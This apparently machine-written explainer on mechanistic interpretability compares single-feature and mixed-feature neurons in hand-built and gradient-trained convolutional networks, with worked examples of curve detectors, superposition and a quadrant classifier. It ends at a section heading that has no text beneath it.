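# Monosemantic and polysemantic neurons in hand-built and gradient-trained convolutional networks

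## What does it mean for a neuron to respond to one feature or to many?

A convolutional neural network processes images through layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons. Some neurons, called monosemantic, respond to one recognisable property of the image, such as a curve at a particular angle. Others, called polysemantic, respond to several properties with nothing obvious in common. One well-known example responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. People who choose a network's weights by hand usually design each neuron to respond to one property. Gradient descent, the automatic procedure that sets the weights of nearly every network in use, produces neurons of both kinds.

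The distinction matters most in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network arrives at its answers. Bereska and Gavves (2024) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that if every neuron were monosemantic, understanding a network would be no harder than describing each neuron and its connections. But both terms depend on what counts as one property, and researchers have not agreed on that.

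### Neurons in a convolutional layer

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of numbers called weights. For example, a filter might have three rows and three columns, with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The layer places this filter over a patch of a greyscale image, in which 0 is black and 1 is white, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the nine products. A patch that is black on the left and white on the right gives a total of 3. A patch of uniform grey gives 0, and one that is white on the left and black on the right gives −3. The layer slides the same filter across the whole image, and the resulting grid of totals shows where the vertical edges are.

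The layer then adds a constant, the bias, to every total and applies an activation function, usually ReLU (rectified linear unit). ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so the −3 above becomes 0 and only dark-to-light edges give nonzero values. The resulting grid is called a channel. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 channels, and each filter in the next layer takes all of them as input, so a filter five pixels wide and five high has 5 × 5 × 64 = 1,600 weights. Combining channels in this way lets later neurons respond to more complicated things than edges.

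"Neuron" here means a whole channel, which is one filter with its activation function, applied at every position. Some texts count each position as a separate neuron, but the positions share their weights, so they all respond to the same pattern. At any one position in the image, the layer outputs a list of numbers, one per neuron, called the activation vector.

In a trained network nobody picks the weights. Training starts from small random numbers. The network classifies a batch of labelled images, and a formula called the loss turns its errors into a single number, L. Calculus gives the derivative of L with respect to each weight w, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

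w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is a small step size. With a derivative of 2 and a step size of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02. The procedure repeats this for many thousands of batches. In ordinary training the loss depends on the network's final answers, perhaps with a penalty on large weights, and no term in it refers to what a single neuron responds to. A neuron that mixes two properties therefore costs nothing unless the mixing makes the answers worse or the weights larger.

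### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at one orientation or a dog's snout. In the simplest case, a neuron responds to a feature if its activation is large when the feature is present and close to zero when it is absent. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require that changing the neuron's activation push the network's behaviour towards or away from the concept. This excludes neurons that are active when the feature is present but have no effect on the output.

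A feature need not sit on a single neuron. It can be a pattern across the layer, with one neuron up a lot, another up a little and a third down, and such a pattern is a direction in the space of activation vectors. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activation vector as a sum,

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

in which W₁ is the direction of the first feature and x₁ is how strongly that feature is present. A monosemantic neuron is then a special case, where one feature's direction runs exactly along that neuron's axis and no other feature touches it. The sum is an assumption about trained networks, and it has support, but Barez and colleagues also list representations that it describes badly.

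Two neurons, A and B, and two features, "curve" and "fur", are enough to show how mixing can arise. In the aligned code, the curve direction is (1, 0) and the fur direction is (0, 1). Rotating both clockwise by 45 degrees gives (0.71, −0.71) for curve and (0.71, 0.71) for fur.

| Curve present | Fur present | Aligned code (A, B) | Rotated code (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| yes | no | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 |
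| no | yes | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| yes | yes | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |

In the rotated code, neuron A goes up for either feature, while B goes up for fur and down for curves. Anyone who examined the neurons one at a time would call both polysemantic. The two feature directions are still at right angles, because their dot product is 0.71 × 0.71 − 0.71 × 0.71 = 0, so a later layer can recover each feature perfectly. It can detect the curve by computing 0.71·A − 0.71·B, which gives 1 in the two rows where the curve is present and 0 in the others. (The table shows values before ReLU, which would set the −0.71 to zero. Adding a bias of 1 to each neuron would prevent this by making every entry positive.) Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the same 45-degree rotation to argue that polysemantic responses are a property of the coordinate system. Rotating the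 axes does not change the angles between the feature directions.

If the rotated code loses nothing, why expect features to line up with neurons? In some parts of some networks, there is no reason to. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix, and the weights applied to the embeddings by its inverse, would change the axes completely without changing the network's behavior.

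ReLU removes that freedom because it acts on each axis separately. Applied to the vector (1, −1), it gives (1, 0). If the same vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) again. The results differ, so the choice of axes affects what the layer computes. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a *privileged basis*, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for its axes. Convolutional layers with ReLU have a privileged basis, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons, but Elhage and colleagues report that they often don't.

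### Several cases of one thing

A neuron can have a single meaning even if it responds to images that look quite different. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces an example in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. Over three layers, the network has two mirrored sets of neurons, one for dog heads facing left and one for those facing right, and each set suppresses the other through negative weights. Some later neurons receive positive input from both sets, so they respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases" and describe the neurons as multifaceted.

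Their glossary also counts polysemantic neurons as multifaceted, since they too respond to several different cases. A dog-head neuron differs from a polysemantic one in that its cases, dog heads facing either way, belong to one underlying variable, which is whether a dog's head is present. A cat's face and the front of a car have no comparable variable in common. Older texts call a neuron with a single underlying variable "pure".

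Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on whether the features it responds to are "unrelated", which is hard to define. The formal definition in Barez and colleagues requires only that a polysemantic neuron respond to, and causally affect behaviour tied to, two *distinct* concepts. Read literally, that would make the dog-head neuron polysemantic, because a head facing left and a head facing right are distinct. The surrounding text refers instead to concepts that a human would see as unrelated, which is closer to how people use the term but makes the label a human judgement.

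The judgement can at least be tested. Suppose somebody proposes that the cat-and-car neuron really responds to sleekness. *What Are Polysemantic Neurons*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that other sleek things should then excite the neuron too. If they don't, the proposal fails. But the test works only for shared properties that someone has thought of.

### The label depends on the choice of features

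A neuron that computes ReLU(x + y) is polysemantic if x and y are separate features and monosemantic if the feature is their sum, though its weights are the same in both cases. Similarly, a neuron that adds up the red, green and blue values of a pixel could be described as mixing three colours, but most people would call it a brightness detector.

Lawrence Chan (2024), in *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity*, gives a case in which sums are what a network needs. A small ReLU network has no multiplication step, but it can approximate the product of x and y through the identity

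xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

by building each square out of straight-line segments. (For x = 5 and y = 3 the two terms are 16 and 1, and the difference is 15.) The network's neurons then respond to x + y and x − y. A researcher who varied x and y one at a time would find that every neuron reacts to both and might well report that they were all polysemantic, in a problem with just two dimensions and plenty of room. Chan thinks that this accounts for some of the neurons that look mixed, though not for the starker cases, where the things a neuron responds to almost certainly have no connection.

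A reader's comment under Chan's essay extends the point with a hypothetical researcher who knows little thermodynamics and is studying a direction that tracks entropy. The direction's activation rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. Because the researcher lacks the concept of entropy, which connects the two cases, they wrongly conclude that the direction must be polysemantic.

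Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* that "feature" is a fuzzy notion, but they consider a neuron clearly polysemantic if it combines inputs that are independent random variables and do not interact. By that standard, x + y is a mixture, whatever the network uses it for. Bereska and Gavves similarly define features as units that cannot be decomposed into simpler independent factors. The sum is arguably a single feature, however, if features are defined by what the network computes rather than by how the data arose. The standard of Scherlis and colleagues is easy to apply in an artificial experiment, where the experimenter made the inputs, but harder to apply to photographs, which do not come with a list of independent variables.

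Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions of a feature.

- **Any function of the input.** This is the most permissive, and it makes the idea of a mixed neuron empty, since every neuron computes some function of the input. Elhage and colleagues object that "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not.
- **A property that humans can understand.** Brightness passes this test and "cat plus car" presumably fails. But the definition excludes anything that people have yet to discover. If AlphaFold, the protein-folding program, relied on some chemical structure unknown to chemists, that structure would not count as a feature until somebody understood it.
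- **A property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.** Curve detectors qualify, because they turn up in one capable vision model after another. On this definition, to call a neuron polysemantic is to predict that a larger network would split its job among several neurons.

Elhage and colleagues wrote with the third definition in mind, though they admitted that it is slightly circular and warned against settling on any definition too early. The third definition usefully suggests an experiment, which is to train a bigger network and look, but it doesn't specify how big the network must be. None of the three definitions has become standard. Two years later, Chan knew of no good definition in the literature. Barez and colleagues tie a feature to a concept and don't commit to its exact mathematical form.

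Whether a neuron is monosemantic or polysemantic is therefore easier to settle in some networks than in others. The builder of a hand-made network has a list of intended features and can check each neuron against it. For a network trained on photographs, the observer has to supply the list, so the number of neurons counted as polysemantic depends partly on which features the observer has names for. The cat-and-car neuron looks polysemantic on any reasonable list, but many others are less clear.

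### Polysemanticity and superposition

Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Since a layer of n neurons can have at most n directions at right angles to one another, at least some of the feature directions must overlap. For example, three feature directions in a layer of two neurons cannot all be at right angles to one another, but they can be spaced evenly, 120 degrees apart.

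People often use "polysemanticity" and "superposition" as if they meant the same thing, a confusion Chan wrote to clear up. Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in neurons. Superposition is one explanation of it, and Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition does occur in small artificial networks. A layer with more features than neurons must have some neurons that serve several features, but neurons can also be mixed without superposition. The rotated code in the table had two features, two neurons and no overlap, and both neurons were still mixed. Barez and colleagues therefore still class superposition as a hypothesis about large language models, and say that observing polysemantic neurons does not establish it.

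Turning the rotated code back by the correct angle would recover two monosemantic axes, but no rotation can do the same for three features in a plane. Chan observes that much older work on "disentangling" representations assumes fewer underlying variables than dimensions, and so can help only with the easier, rotated case. Chan had no demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real network, and expected superposition to account for a substantial fraction of the mixing that researchers see.

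## What do neurons do in networks whose weights were set by hand?

People rarely set a network's weights by hand, because for most tasks nobody knows what the weights should be. Chris Olah, lead author of *Zoom In*, makes this point in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. No one can write a program by hand that classifies photographs well, but people can train a network to do it. Hand-built networks therefore do small tasks or copy a small part of a trained network. In most of the examples below, each neuron has one function. People built the exceptions to see what happens when neurons are scarce.

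### Curve detectors written from scratch

The main convolutional example copies part of InceptionV1. Ten neurons in the network's fifth layer respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. For the last, they used their understanding of how the network detects curves to set all the weights of a new circuit by hand, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

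The circuit starts with edges. Its first neurons are Gabor filters, whose weights form a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades out towards the rim. A common formula for such weights is

w(u, v) = sin(2πu/λ) · exp(−(u² + v²)/2σ²)

where u is the distance from the centre across the edge, v is the distance along it, λ sets the width of the stripes and σ sets the size of the patch. Turning the u and v axes gives a filter for an edge at another angle, so one line of code can produce a whole family of edge detectors.

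The next neurons join edges that lie end to end into short lines. Later neurons join these short lines into longer lines and small curves, since a small curve is a few short edges, each turned slightly from the one before. The full curve detectors then combine the lines and small curves. In InceptionV1, a five-by-five grid of weights connects each small-curve neuron to each full-curve neuron, with one weight for each relative position. When the two neurons have the same orientation, the strong positive weights form an arc shaped like the curve. At each point on the arc, the full detector gets positive input from lines and small curves that are tangent to the arc there.

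In the recorded talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah explains that the earlier curve detectors excite later ones of the same orientation and, through negative weights, inhibit those of the opposite orientation. The inhibition probably corrects a flaw in the earlier detectors, which also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees. For example, with invented numbers, an early detector might output 1 for its own curve and 0.3 for the opposite one. If a full detector subtracts the output of the early detector for the opposite curve from the output of the early detector for its own, it gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for its own curve and 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 for the opposite one, which ReLU turns into 0. InceptionV1's full curve detectors do lack the weak second response.

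The weights between two curve detectors depend on the angle between them, and rotating both detectors rotates the pattern of weights. This makes the circuit much easier to write down than its size suggests. The last step alone needs 2,500 weights (10 early detectors × 10 full detectors × 25 weights per pair), but a single rule can generate them all from two angles and a position. The whole circuit has about 50,000 parameters, the figure Olah gave in his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours for the largest circuit that researchers had carefully understood.

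A small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of conference slides, Olah calls the result a "clean room reimplementation", a software term for re-creating a program without looking at its code. Olah built this first version, and Nick Cammarata expanded it for publication. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then compared the hand-made neurons with InceptionV1's by showing both the same artificial curves. The hand-made neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

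The hand-made curve detectors were not robust to changes in colour and texture, whereas InceptionV1's respond to a curve largely regardless of its colour, brightness or texture. The hand-set weights therefore captured the main algorithm but missed something that the trained weights do. Olah and colleagues did not understand the role of many smaller weights in the trained circuit, and some of those may be responsible for the difference. They also concede that their seven arguments can't rule out a rare second kind of image that excites the trained neurons. The match on drawn curves shows that a circuit of single-feature neurons is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the original neurons do nothing else.

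This example is also limited because Olah and Cammarata copied neurons that they already believed to be monosemantic, so the copies were bound to be monosemantic too. Even for curves, the trained network is less tidy than the copy, since some of its curve detectors are not apparent in any single neuron. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) found these additional detectors with sparse autoencoders, which search for directions spread across many neurons.

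However, designers who were not copying a trained network have made similar choices. *From Neural Units to Constant Curvature Representations of Contour Shape*, an abstract from vision science, describes hand-designed curve filters called arclets. An arclet consists of three Gabor filters placed along a circle, and the angle through which the contour turns from one filter to the next sets how tight the curve is. The model has 78 arclets, one for each combination of six scales and 13 angles (six in each direction, plus zero for straight lines). A patent titled *Curvature selective convolution filters for visual processing* describes how to build such features into a convolutional network in advance. That network likewise has one layer of neurons for orientations, followed by neurons for curve segments and neurons for nearly straight contours.

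### A network derived with algebra

The curve program was based on a study of a trained network. In *From Compass and Ruler to Convolution and Nonlinearity*, Dagès, Lindenbaum and Bruckstein (2023) instead took a much smaller problem, derived every weight from the task, and then compared the result with what training had produced.

The input is a row of brightness values along a line from 0 to 1. It shows a pulse of uniform brightness, centred at ½, on a darker uniform background. The network has to output the pulse's radius, r, which is half its width. It has a single convolutional neuron, and its output is a weighted sum of that neuron's activations at every position, plus a constant.

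For pulses brighter than their background, the design works as follows. The filter is a one-dimensional edge detector, with an output that is positive at the left edge of the pulse, negative at the right edge and zero elsewhere. The size of both peaks depends on the contrast between pulse and background, which is a nuisance, because the radius does not depend on contrast. The bias gets rid of the problem at one of the two edges. Take a bias of 0.1 and two pulses, one with a contrast of 0.4 and one with a contrast of 0.8:

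| | Flat stretches | Left edge | Right edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter output, contrast 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| After bias and ReLU | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Filter output, contrast 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| After bias and ReLU | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The left peak still varies with contrast, but at the right edge the activation always drops from 0.1 to 0. The bias has to be positive to produce this drop, and small enough that the activation reaches zero even for faint pulses. Otherwise, the size of the drop would again depend on contrast.

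The weighted sum then has to find where the drop is. Its weights are zero over the left half of the line, which discards the left peak. Over the right half they fall in a straight line:

a(½ + r) = (¼ − r) / (2Δ · b)

where b is the bias and 2Δ is the width of the drop. These weights add up to zero, so without a drop the constant activation of 0.1 would contribute nothing. The drop removes an amount equal to its width times its depth times the weight at that position, which is 2Δ · b · a(½ + r) = ¼ − r. With a final constant of ¼, the output is ¼ − (¼ − r) = r. For a pulse of radius 0.1, for instance, the drop removes 0.15 from 0.25 and leaves 0.1.

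The neuron in this design measures only how brightness changes from left to right. Dagès and colleagues report that the learned weights closely resemble the designed ones, and they attribute the visible differences mostly to their simplifying assumptions, such as a signal without noise or blur. But the resemblance is weak evidence that training favours single-feature neurons in general. They show that a filter of this type is the only correct choice for the task, and a network with one neuron had hardly any room for an alternative.

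The same network fails if some pulses are darker than their background. The drop then moves to the left half, where the weights are zero, while a peak that varies with contrast appears on the right. Dagès and colleagues prove that under mild assumptions no choice of weights fixes this. The network they trained on both kinds of pulse also failed to estimate the radius correctly. Their main remedy was to add a second convolutional layer, which flips the signal and cuts off the remaining peak.

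### Four neurons for two signs

When a task has more than one feature, a network designed by hand and a trained one can be arranged differently. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) built an example by hand and also trained networks of the same size. These networks are fully connected, which makes them simpler than convolutional networks. Each neuron receives every output of the previous layer, and no filter slides over an image.

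The input is a point (x, y) with both coordinates between −3 and 3, and the network has to tell which quadrant the point is in. The hand-built version has four neurons in its first layer, one for each sign of each coordinate:

n₁ = ReLU(x), n₂ = ReLU(−x), n₃ = ReLU(−y), n₄ = ReLU(y)

Bleher counts the four conditions x > 0, x < 0, y < 0 and y > 0 as the features, so each neuron has exactly one. The second layer has a neuron for each quadrant. It adds the two signs that belong to the quadrant and subtracts the other two, with a slightly larger weight:

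- top right: n₅ = ReLU(n₁ − 1.25n₂ − 1.25n₃ + n₄)
- top left: n₆ = ReLU(−1.25n₁ + n₂ − 1.25n₃ + n₄)
- bottom left: n₇ = ReLU(−1.25n₁ + n₂ + n₃ − 1.25n₄)
- bottom right: n₈ = ReLU(n₁ − 1.25n₂ + n₃ − 1.25n₄)

The output layer copies these four values, and the largest one gives the answer. For the point (2, 1), the first layer gives n₁ = 2, n₂ = 0, n₃ = 0 and n₄ = 1. The top-right neuron then gets 2 + 1 = 3. The top-left neuron gets −2.5 + 1 = −1.5 and the bottom-left neuron gets −2.5 − 1.25 = −3.75, both of which become 0. The bottom-right neuron gets 2 − 1.25 = 0.75. The largest value is 3, so the network's answer is top right, which is correct.

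The 0.75 means that the bottom-right neuron is active for a point outside its quadrant. Within the top-right quadrant, this happens wherever y is less than 0.8x, which is 40 percent of the area. It never changes the answer, since x + y is always larger there than x − 1.25y, and the network classified all 1,000 of Bleher's test points correctly. Still, even a neuron designed for one purpose can respond to inputs that its description leaves out. The first-layer neurons fit their descriptions better, and Bleher calls the network "monosemantic" because of them.

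Bleher then trained a network with the same layers on two million random points, and it reached an accuracy of 0.997. In its first layer, two neurons depended mainly on one coordinate and the other two mixed both. There were enough neurons for each feature to have its own, so a shortage of neurons does not explain the mixing. Mixing barely reduced accuracy here, because the second layer can combine mixed neurons into quadrants almost as well as unmixed ones. This is a single network trained on a toy problem, and the neurons might respond to different features in another run. But the hand-built weights show that a perfect solution with unmixed neurons exists, and this training run did not reach it.

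To compare how the neurons depend on one another, Bleher also gradually moved the input to bring a chosen neuron or group of neurons to zero, and recorded which others changed along the way. In the hand-built network, every quadrant gave the same pattern once the neurons were relabelled, with ten links between pairs of neurons and four among groups of three. Bleher could explain each link from the design. The trained network gave a different pattern for each quadrant, with groups of up to five neurons, and Bleher could not explain them because the trained network's logic is unknown. Networks with random, untrained weights produced patterns of similar size, so the complexity of the trained network's patterns can't simply be attributed to its mixed neurons.

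### Why designers keep features apart

These works describe their designs more than the habits behind them, so readers must partly infer why each neuron was given one job.

One likely reason is that people write networks the way they write programs. In the recorded talk, Olah compares a neuron, or a combination of neurons that represents a feature, to a variable in a computer program. A programmer writes source code with named variables and then compiles it, whereas training produces weights from an objective without anything like source code in between. The Python program for the curve circuit is source code in this sense. Dagès and colleagues ask what a "neural engineer" would do and consider a series of common operations, adapting each to what neurons can compute. Someone who already thinks of "x > 0" as a separate item will naturally give it its own neuron, although none of these authors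 puts it quite that way.

Designers can also add neurons when they need more. Dagès and colleagues added a layer when one was not enough, and the designers of the arclets used 78 kinds. Gradient descent normally can only change what the existing neurons do, because their number is fixed before training.

Separate neurons are also easier to check and change. In the four-neuron design, moving Bleher's vertical boundary from x = 0 to x = 1 would change the biases of n₁ and n₂, giving ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − x), and leave the two neurons for y unchanged. If every neuron depended on x, they would all need new biases. The curve circuit was built solely for checking, by comparing each artificial neuron with the trained neuron it imitated.

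The last reason is also an inference. Training will give a neuron a second function if that lowers the loss, but a designer has no such incentive. Once the four-neuron classifier labels every point correctly, its designer gains nothing by reducing it to three neurons.

If this account is correct, we should expect designers to start making features share neurons when they have too few neurons or want to study sharing itself. There are examples of both.

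### Hand-built networks that share neurons

Bleher also built a version of the quadrant classifier with only three neurons in the first layer, in order to force them to mix the coordinates:

n₁ = ReLU(x + y), n₂ = ReLU(−x + y), n₃ = ReLU(−x − y)

The three neurons in the first layer measure how far the point lies towards the top right, the top left and the bottom left. None measures the bottom right, so the network represents that quadrant by the absence of activity in this layer. The second layer copies the three values and adds a fourth neuron, ReLU(2 − n₁ − n₂ − n₃), which is active when all three are close to zero.

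For (2, 1), the three first-layer neurons output 3, 0 and 0, and the network correctly classifies the point as top right. For (2, −2), all three output 0, the fourth second-layer neuron gets 2, and the network correctly classifies the point as bottom right. But for (2.5, −0.5), the first neuron outputs 2, which brings the fourth second-layer neuron down to 0, and the network wrongly classifies the point as top right. It classifies bottom-right points correctly only in the band where x + y is between −1 and 1, which leaves out four-ninths of the quadrant. It also misclassifies some points near the centre, and its overall accuracy is 0.866.

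Sharing neurons is not what makes this network inaccurate. The network that Bleher trained with the same three-neuron layer reached 0.999.

| First-layer neurons | How the weights were set | Neurons that mix x and y | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | by hand | 0 | 1.000 |
| 4 | by training | 2 | 0.997 |
| 3 | by hand | 3 | 0.866 |
| 3 | by training | 1 | 0.999 |

With three neurons, the hand-built network is more mixed than the trained one, the reverse of the usual contrast. Bleher points out that the labels "monosemantic" and "polysemantic" would swap if the features were x + y and y − x, because each neuron in the three-neuron design would then depend on one feature and each neuron in the four-neuron design on both. One reason to prefer x and y here is that the quadrant boundaries lie along those axes.

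A hand-built network with mixed neurons is useful for testing methods for finding them, because its builder knows which neurons are mixed. In the three-neuron design, the number of links to other neurons did not identify the mixed neurons, although Bleher had expected a polysemantic neuron to stand out by having many. The neuron with the most links was the one for the bottom-right quadrant, which belonged to 14 of the largest groups. The six neurons that mix the coordinates (the three in the first layer and their copies in the second) each belonged to between two and seven.

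Other researchers have deliberately made computations share neurons, to find out how much a layer of limited size can compute. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, describe a construction that Adler and Shavit published a year earlier. It evaluates many statements of the form "x₃ and x₆ are both true", where each input is 0 or 1. One neuron can do this for one pair, since ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1) is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The construction instead assigns each pair a *code*, a set of several neurons that all perform the same calculation. In a simplified example from the paper, the code for x₃ and x₆ consists of neurons 4 and 10. The codes for different pairs can share neurons as long as the overlap is small.

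A smaller example has three neurons and three pairs of inputs (a₁ and a₂, b₁ and b₂, c₁ and c₂). The a pair uses neurons 1 and 2, the b pair uses neurons 1 and 3, and the c pair uses neurons 2 and 3. Each neuron adds its four inputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. To check whether both inputs in a pair are on, the next layer adds the outputs of that pair's two neurons and tests whether the total is at least 2.

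| Inputs equal to 1 | Neurons 1, 2, 3 | Total for a | Total for b | Total for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| a₁, b₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a₁, b₁, c₁ | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the first row, the *a* pair is complete and only its total reaches 2. In the second row, no pair is complete, but neuron 1 is active anyway because it receives one input from each of two pairs. This error doesn't affect the result, because the second neuron in each code stays at 0. In the third row, three such errors occur together, so the network wrongly classifies all three pairs as complete. The scheme is reliable as long as at most two inputs are 1 at the same time.

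Every neuron in this example is polysemantic by design. Using three neurons for three pairs saves nothing, but the number of possible codes grows much faster than the number of neurons. Four neurons form six pairs and ten form 45, so ten neurons could compute 45 such statements if few enough inputs were active at once. Rarely active features are also central to the theory of why training would mix features. According to Adler and colleagues, the 2024 construction provably works for networks of any size, within certain limits on the number of features.

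Adler and colleagues still began this construction with a list of separate features. They propose describing each layer's weight matrix as a product of two matrices. One decodes the previous layer's codes into a list with one entry per feature, and the other spreads each entry over the neurons of its new code. Each feature therefore has its own entry in the list, and features share neurons only when the designer assigns them to neurons. This fits the idea that people design with named variables, and it suggests that designers give each feature its own neuron only while neurons are plentiful.

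To see whether gradient descent would arrive at anything similar, Adler and colleagues trained small networks, most with one hidden layer, on logical formulas of this kind. They found overlapping codes in the learned weights.

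## What have researchers found in neurons trained by gradient descent?

Adler and colleagues knew which features their small networks needed because they had written the logical formulas themselves. For a network trained on photographs, researchers have to infer what each neuron responds to from the network's behaviour and weights. In convolutional image classifiers, they have found many neurons that have one clear meaning and many that respond to unrelated things. Estimates of the polysemantic share in the last convolutional layer of one well-studied network range from 31 percent to about 85 percent, largely because researchers counted differently.

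### Ways of examining a neuron

The simplest method is to run a large set of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. These images show what the neuron responds to in practice, but they don't separate things that usually occur together. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) gives the example of a neuron whose top images all show planes, which could be recognising planes or planes in the sky. The top few images can also leave out a whole category that the neuron responds to. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a neuron whose top nine images all show human faces, although it also responds to the faces of a cat and a lion.

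A second method creates an image instead of searching for one. It starts from random noise and uses the same calculus as training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here x stands for the pixel values, a for the neuron's activation and η for a small step size. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) trace the idea to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan. Every change to the image is made to raise the activation, so the result separates features that cause the neuron to activate from those that merely accompany them. Without constraints, however, the procedure produces noisy patterns that excite the neuron but resemble nothing recognisable, so researchers add penalties that favour more natural images.

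An optimised image also tends to show only one of the things that excite a neuron. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, deals with this by optimising several images at once and adding a "diversity term" that favours differences between them. For one neuron in InceptionV1, the ordinary optimised image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the varied images had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron mostly responds to the texture of fur. The photographs that excited it were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. The diversity term can also mislead, because it sometimes adds unrelated details to make the images different.

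In a third method, long used by neuroscientists, researchers draw artificial images, vary one property at a time, and plot the neuron's activation against that property to get a tuning curve. Olah and colleagues drew images of curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. They found that each curve detector responded only to curves near its own orientation, and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. They also rotated photographs that excited one detector. As its activation faded, the detector for the next orientation became active. Such tests are precise, but they cover only the properties that the experimenter thought to vary, so a tuning curve for orientation would look the same even if the neuron also responded to violins.

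Reading the weights avoids this dependence on the choice of images and could in principle reveal even a rare second cause of activation. But it requires understanding the neurons in the previous layer, and it becomes unreliable when many small weights have no known purpose. Researchers can also study a neuron's downstream effects. Feucht and Bau describe an experiment in which removing a single "snow" neuron lowered a scene classifier's accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 percent. This is good evidence that the neuron helps with ski resorts, but it doesn't show what else the neuron does.

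### The first reports of mixed neurons

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, aimed to show the different kinds of image that excite a single neuron. They used a variant of AlexNet, a 2012 classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The last layer has one neuron for each of 1,000 categories. Its "grocery store" neuron has to respond to both rows of vegetables and shop fronts. Earlier optimisation methods tended to blend such different images into one confused picture.

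Nguyen and colleagues grouped the images by the activations they produced in the network, averaged the 15 images nearest each group's centre, and started the optimisation from that average instead of from noise. This gave separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers for the "bell pepper" neuron. For neurons in the earlier layers, which have no category of their own, they grouped the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that excited each neuron most.

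The facets of a neuron became more varied with depth. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed in rotation, pose and colour, and in later layers in the number and type of objects. One would expect this pattern if each neuron had a single meaning and deeper neurons responded to theirs under more conditions.

More surprisingly, neurons in the first two fully connected layers often seemed to be what the paper calls "an amalgam of very different, high level concepts". One neuron's optimised image combined a turtle with a scuba diver, and its top 15 photographs also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that it might be a "something underwater" neuron, but they also considered that their grouping might have failed to separate the images cleanly. Two other visualisation methods did not show which explanation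 was right. The neurons in the final layer looked less mixed, as expected, since training assigns each of them to one category.

The turtle neuron plausibly has a single meaning. A year later, *Feature Visualization* presented neuron 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, which is harder to explain with a single meaning. Its images, when optimised with the diversity term, showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that this suggested neurons might not be the right units for understanding a network.

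In 2020, Olah and colleagues returned to the same neuron, which they called 4e:55, and described it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They ruled out a shared property because the optimised images contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars. If the neuron responded to something common to all of these, such as a smooth curved surface, optimisation should have produced that surface, and whiskers would have added little.

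This argument is good but not conclusive. It relies on optimised images, and the diversity term used to make them is known to add stray details, including eyes. But stray details would not explain whole car fronts, and photographs of cats and of cars also excite the neuron. Olah and colleagues also traced how a feature for cars comes to share neurons with other features. This is a different kind of evidence, and it bears on why mixing happens.

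Other networks have similar neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two that Dreyer and colleagues reported in 2024, from the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a deeper classifier. One responds to lipstick and wild boars. The other responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds, although the first two are both round dials and might count as one feature.

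### Do neurons line up with features better than other directions do?

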